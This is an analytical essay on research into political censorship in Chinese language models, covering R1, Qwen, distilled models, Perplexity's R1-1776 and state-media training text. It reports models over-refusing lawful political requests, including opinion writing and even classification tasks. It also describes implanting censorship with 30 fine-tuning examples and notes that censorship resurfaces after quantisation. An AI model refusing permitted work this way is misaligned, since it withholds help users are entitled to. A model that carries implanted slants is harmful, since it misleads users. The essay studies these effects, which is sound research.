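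### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues showed how little training censorship can require. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 1,000 examples that other researchers had compiled to teach models to reason, mixed with up to 30 prompts about Taiwan and R1's censored replies. They then tested the model on 200 other Taiwan prompts, using GPT-4.1 to judge whether each reply was censored.

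| Taiwan examples added to the 1,000 | Replies in those examples | New Taiwan prompts censored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | Template answers | 82.0 |
| 10, one from each of ten subtopics | Template answers | 84.5 |
| 10, with R1's replies replaced | The same refusal every time | 98.5 |
| 30, chosen at random | Template answers | 95.5 |

Thirty examples, or about 3% of the training data, led the model to censor 191 of the 200 new prompts. Choosing varied rather than random examples made a difference of only five prompts. A fixed refusal sentence worked much better than different official statements, perhaps because it is easier to memorise.

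The added examples had little effect on the model's other abilities. It got 84.6% of 500 maths problems right without them and 81.2% after training with 30 Taiwan examples. On a set of difficult science questions, its score rose from 41.9% to 43.4%.

As Naseh and colleagues added training examples, the model also censored more of the prompts on ten sensitive subjects other than Taiwan. It began to answer ordinary questions in biology, chemistry and physics without writing a reasoning trace first, though the researchers point out that those answers weren't necessarily wrong.

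This undermines the opposite inference to Webster's, that censorship covering many subjects must have taken a great deal of work. In a separate test of R1, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, the category with the lowest rate, it censored two thirds. DeepSeek might have achieved this with a few examples per category, or with examples for only some categories if the censorship spread to the rest. So if R1 censors a minor subject, DeepSeek may never have chosen that subject.

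The thirty training examples may have strengthened censorship that Alibaba had already trained into Qwen2.5-7B. Frank found that the model gave propaganda in nearly all its replies to provocative questions in Chinese, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with a model from outside China. The 200 test prompts came from the same collection as the training examples, and Naseh and colleagues report no indirect versions of them. The test therefore measured how widely the censorship spread, but not how well it held up against indirect prompts.

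Researchers could extend the experiment to replace the invented probabilities in the calculation above with measured ones. They could train some copies of a model on 30 examples and others on thousands that include stories, role-play and long conversations, then try the same indirect prompts on every copy and compare the bypass rates.

### What R1's relatives inherited

Comparing R1 with related models also helps show where its censorship came from. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so the two models learned from largely the same bulk text. Yet V3 gave template answers to only 12.9% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and refused another 0.5%, mostly about Tiananmen. If the bulk text had caused the censorship, V3 should have censored about as much as R1.

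The comparison exaggerates the difference between R1 and V3 because the researchers chose prompts based on how R1 reacted to them. V3's figure also leaves out steered answers, and The Decoder found that V3 gave a sanitised account of 1989 when asked directly. Still, R1 censored most categories almost completely even on questions that weren't chosen this way, so most of its template answers probably come from post-training rather than from the pretraining text.

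R1's censorship also seems to be tied to subjects rather than particular English words, because it carries over to other languages. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate all the prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. If English words triggered the censorship, it should have disappeared in Farsi, which uses a different script. DeepSeek is also unlikely to have written many training examples about Chinese politics in Farsi, so the censorship there probably generalised from training in other languages.

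Naseh and colleagues suggest that the lower rates reflect how much attention each language received in training. R1 may also have been worse at recognising the subjects in Farsi, or GPT-4o may have softened some questions in translation. The English rate is 100% only because of how the researchers selected the prompts, so it isn't a fair baseline. Judging by the Korean figure, the frank answers in the Internet Governance Project's conversation seem to have been unusual for R1 in Korean, although the questions were different.

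DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, a process called distillation. These models censored at most 0.3% of the same prompts, mostly ones about Tiananmen. If 30 censored examples among 1,000 are enough to teach censorship, the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used probably contained very few censored ones.

However, Rager and colleagues found extensive censorship in the largest distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, which refused only 0.15% of the prompts in the other study. They had the model write six requests about each sensitive term and counted the term as refused if the model wouldn't write or answer at least half of them. By this test, it refused subjects including Taiwan, Xinjiang, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on which DeepSeek based it, refused none of these subjects, so the refusals came from DeepSeek's training.

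The two studies use different questions and different definitions of a refusal. Small differences in how the testers start the model's output may also matter, as they seem to with the smaller distilled models. The 0.15% is therefore weak evidence that the model has no censorship, since the prompts and settings of that test may not have brought it out.

Perplexity's attempt to remove the censorship from R1 is the clearest case of considerable effort producing brittle results. The company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-weight version of the result, R1-1776, with each weight stored as a 16-bit number and again after quantisation, which compressed the weights to 8 bits to save memory. The 16-bit version refused none of ten groups of subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party,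 while the 8-bit version refused all ten. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit version left its reasoning trace empty and gave R1's stock refusal.

The model can't have learned R1's exact refusal sentence from the rounding of its weights, so the sentence must have survived the retraining. Perplexity had therefore suppressed the censorship without erasing it. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service was running the compressed version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The fix may explain why Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1-1776 when they tested it through Perplexity's service, though they may also have tested a different size of the model.

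Perplexity did more than the bare minimum, although Webster's reasoning would suggest otherwise because the refusals returned so quickly. It used 40,000 prompts and tested the result for censorship, but only in its uncompressed form.

### State media in the bulk text

Official views can get into a model through the text it is trained on, as well as through post-training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how much text written or selected by the Chinese state ends up in training data. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset drawn from the web, for long overlaps with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

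More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in the dataset. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would keep most of the copied text.

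The dataset is public, but commercial developers don't publish their training data. To check whether commercial models had been trained on similar text, Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They gave Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with little Chinese in its original training, extra bulk training on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. Each version then got the same standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave replies in Chinese that were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to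 the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect.

Four models, none of them trained to censor, gave three different answers when asked whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web pages said that it was. The one trained on ordinary state news called China a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news rejected the claim and cited the "people's democracy".

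This is good evidence that bulk text can produce steered answers, but it explains R1's template answers much less well. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the replies were, not whether the model declined to answer, and the bulk text that R1 and V3 share can't explain why R1 censors so much more than V3. Plausibly, the text supplies much of the official account, while post-training determines when the model gives it or refuses.

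The effect also extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their national language, commercial models gave more favourable answers about the government in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The researchers call this result correlational because these countries also differ in other ways.

When a developer publishes both the final model and the version from before post-training, testers can partly separate the two causes by having both versions continue the same text about a sensitive event. Any slant in the earlier version must come from the bulk text, and any that appears only in the final version must come from post-training.

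### What Chinese rules ask of developers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu define censorship more narrowly, as restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. By this definition, a slant that a model picks up from its training text is not censorship. The definition suits a study of regulation, but testers can't apply it from a model's replies alone, because the same official statement could come from required restrictions or from training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes the related point that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it follows, and that outsiders find these influences hard to separate.

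Chinese rules from 2023 require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The country's security standard for generative AI is commonly described as requiring two sets of test questions, one that a model should refuse and one that it should answer. A model that refused everything related to politics would do worse on these tests than one that refused only the most sensitive questions and gave safe official answers to the rest.

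If the test questions are mostly direct, a developer gains nothing by making the censorship hold up in a novel or a long conversation. Webster may therefore be right that DeepSeek did only what the authorities required, but the evidence for this would be the content of the tests rather than the ease of getting past the censorship.

The study by Liu and colleagues shows how differently companies can carry out the same rules. The table shows how often each Chinese model refused English requests about lawful political activity, and the gap in refusal rates between requests to mobilise others and requests to express an opinion.

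| Model | Refused, set in China (%) | Refused, set in a foreign democracy (%) | Mobilising minus expressing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6 | 61.1 | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 | 12.5 | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 11.1 | +19 |

Doubao and Qwen refused far more often when the user wanted to mobilise people, while DeepSeek's refusals depended almost entirely on where the request was set. The 27-point average gap is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek was doing more than reacting to certain words. DeepSeek refused so many requests set in China that the type of activity could hardly raise the number, but nothing in the table suggests that it had learned a policy about mobilisation.

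The results for the other three models, taken together, are harder to explain with a word habit. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people organise. The Chinese models followed a similar pattern. On average, they refused 53.7% of requests to organise peaceful activity in support of government policy, compared with 23.6% of requests to write in support of it. American models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to write, by about 15 points, so some of the gap is general caution.

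The Chinese models also refused 41.7% of requests to write criticism of the government that didn't involve organising anyone. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had mistaken these for attempts to organise by asking them only to classify the requests, which were in Chinese. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the requests to express an opinion as not mobilising anyone. They could tell these requests from attempts to organise but still refused some of them.

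Doubao refused even to classify requests about mobilisation in China 61 of 72 times, but it never refused to classify requests about unpolitical events such as a book drive. The refusals could come from a trained policy that applies to any task on the subject, or from a filter that blocks the text before the model processes it. Liu and colleagues used the providers' online services, so they can't tell which.

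They offer three other explanations for why the models refuse more than they need to. Developers may prefer to refuse too much because the authorities punish them more for allowing too much. Training against other kinds of harm may have spread to political requests, as the Taiwan training spread to other subjects. Or the bulk text may have taught the models to treat criticism as dangerous. All three fit the refusal rates, and choosing between them would require information about the training.

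Rager and colleagues' method has the same limitation. It can find the subjects that a model refuses, but it can't show whether the developer chose them or the refusals spread from something else. They could check its findings only on Tulu 3, whose developers published the data they used to teach it what to refuse. The method recovered about 30 of the 36 topics in that data, and asking the model to list its forbidden topics recovered 28. Refusals can therefore reveal fairly well which subjects a developer trained the model to refuse, at least in a small model with a simple set of rules. The same check wasn't possible for R1 because DeepSeek hasn't published the equivalent data.
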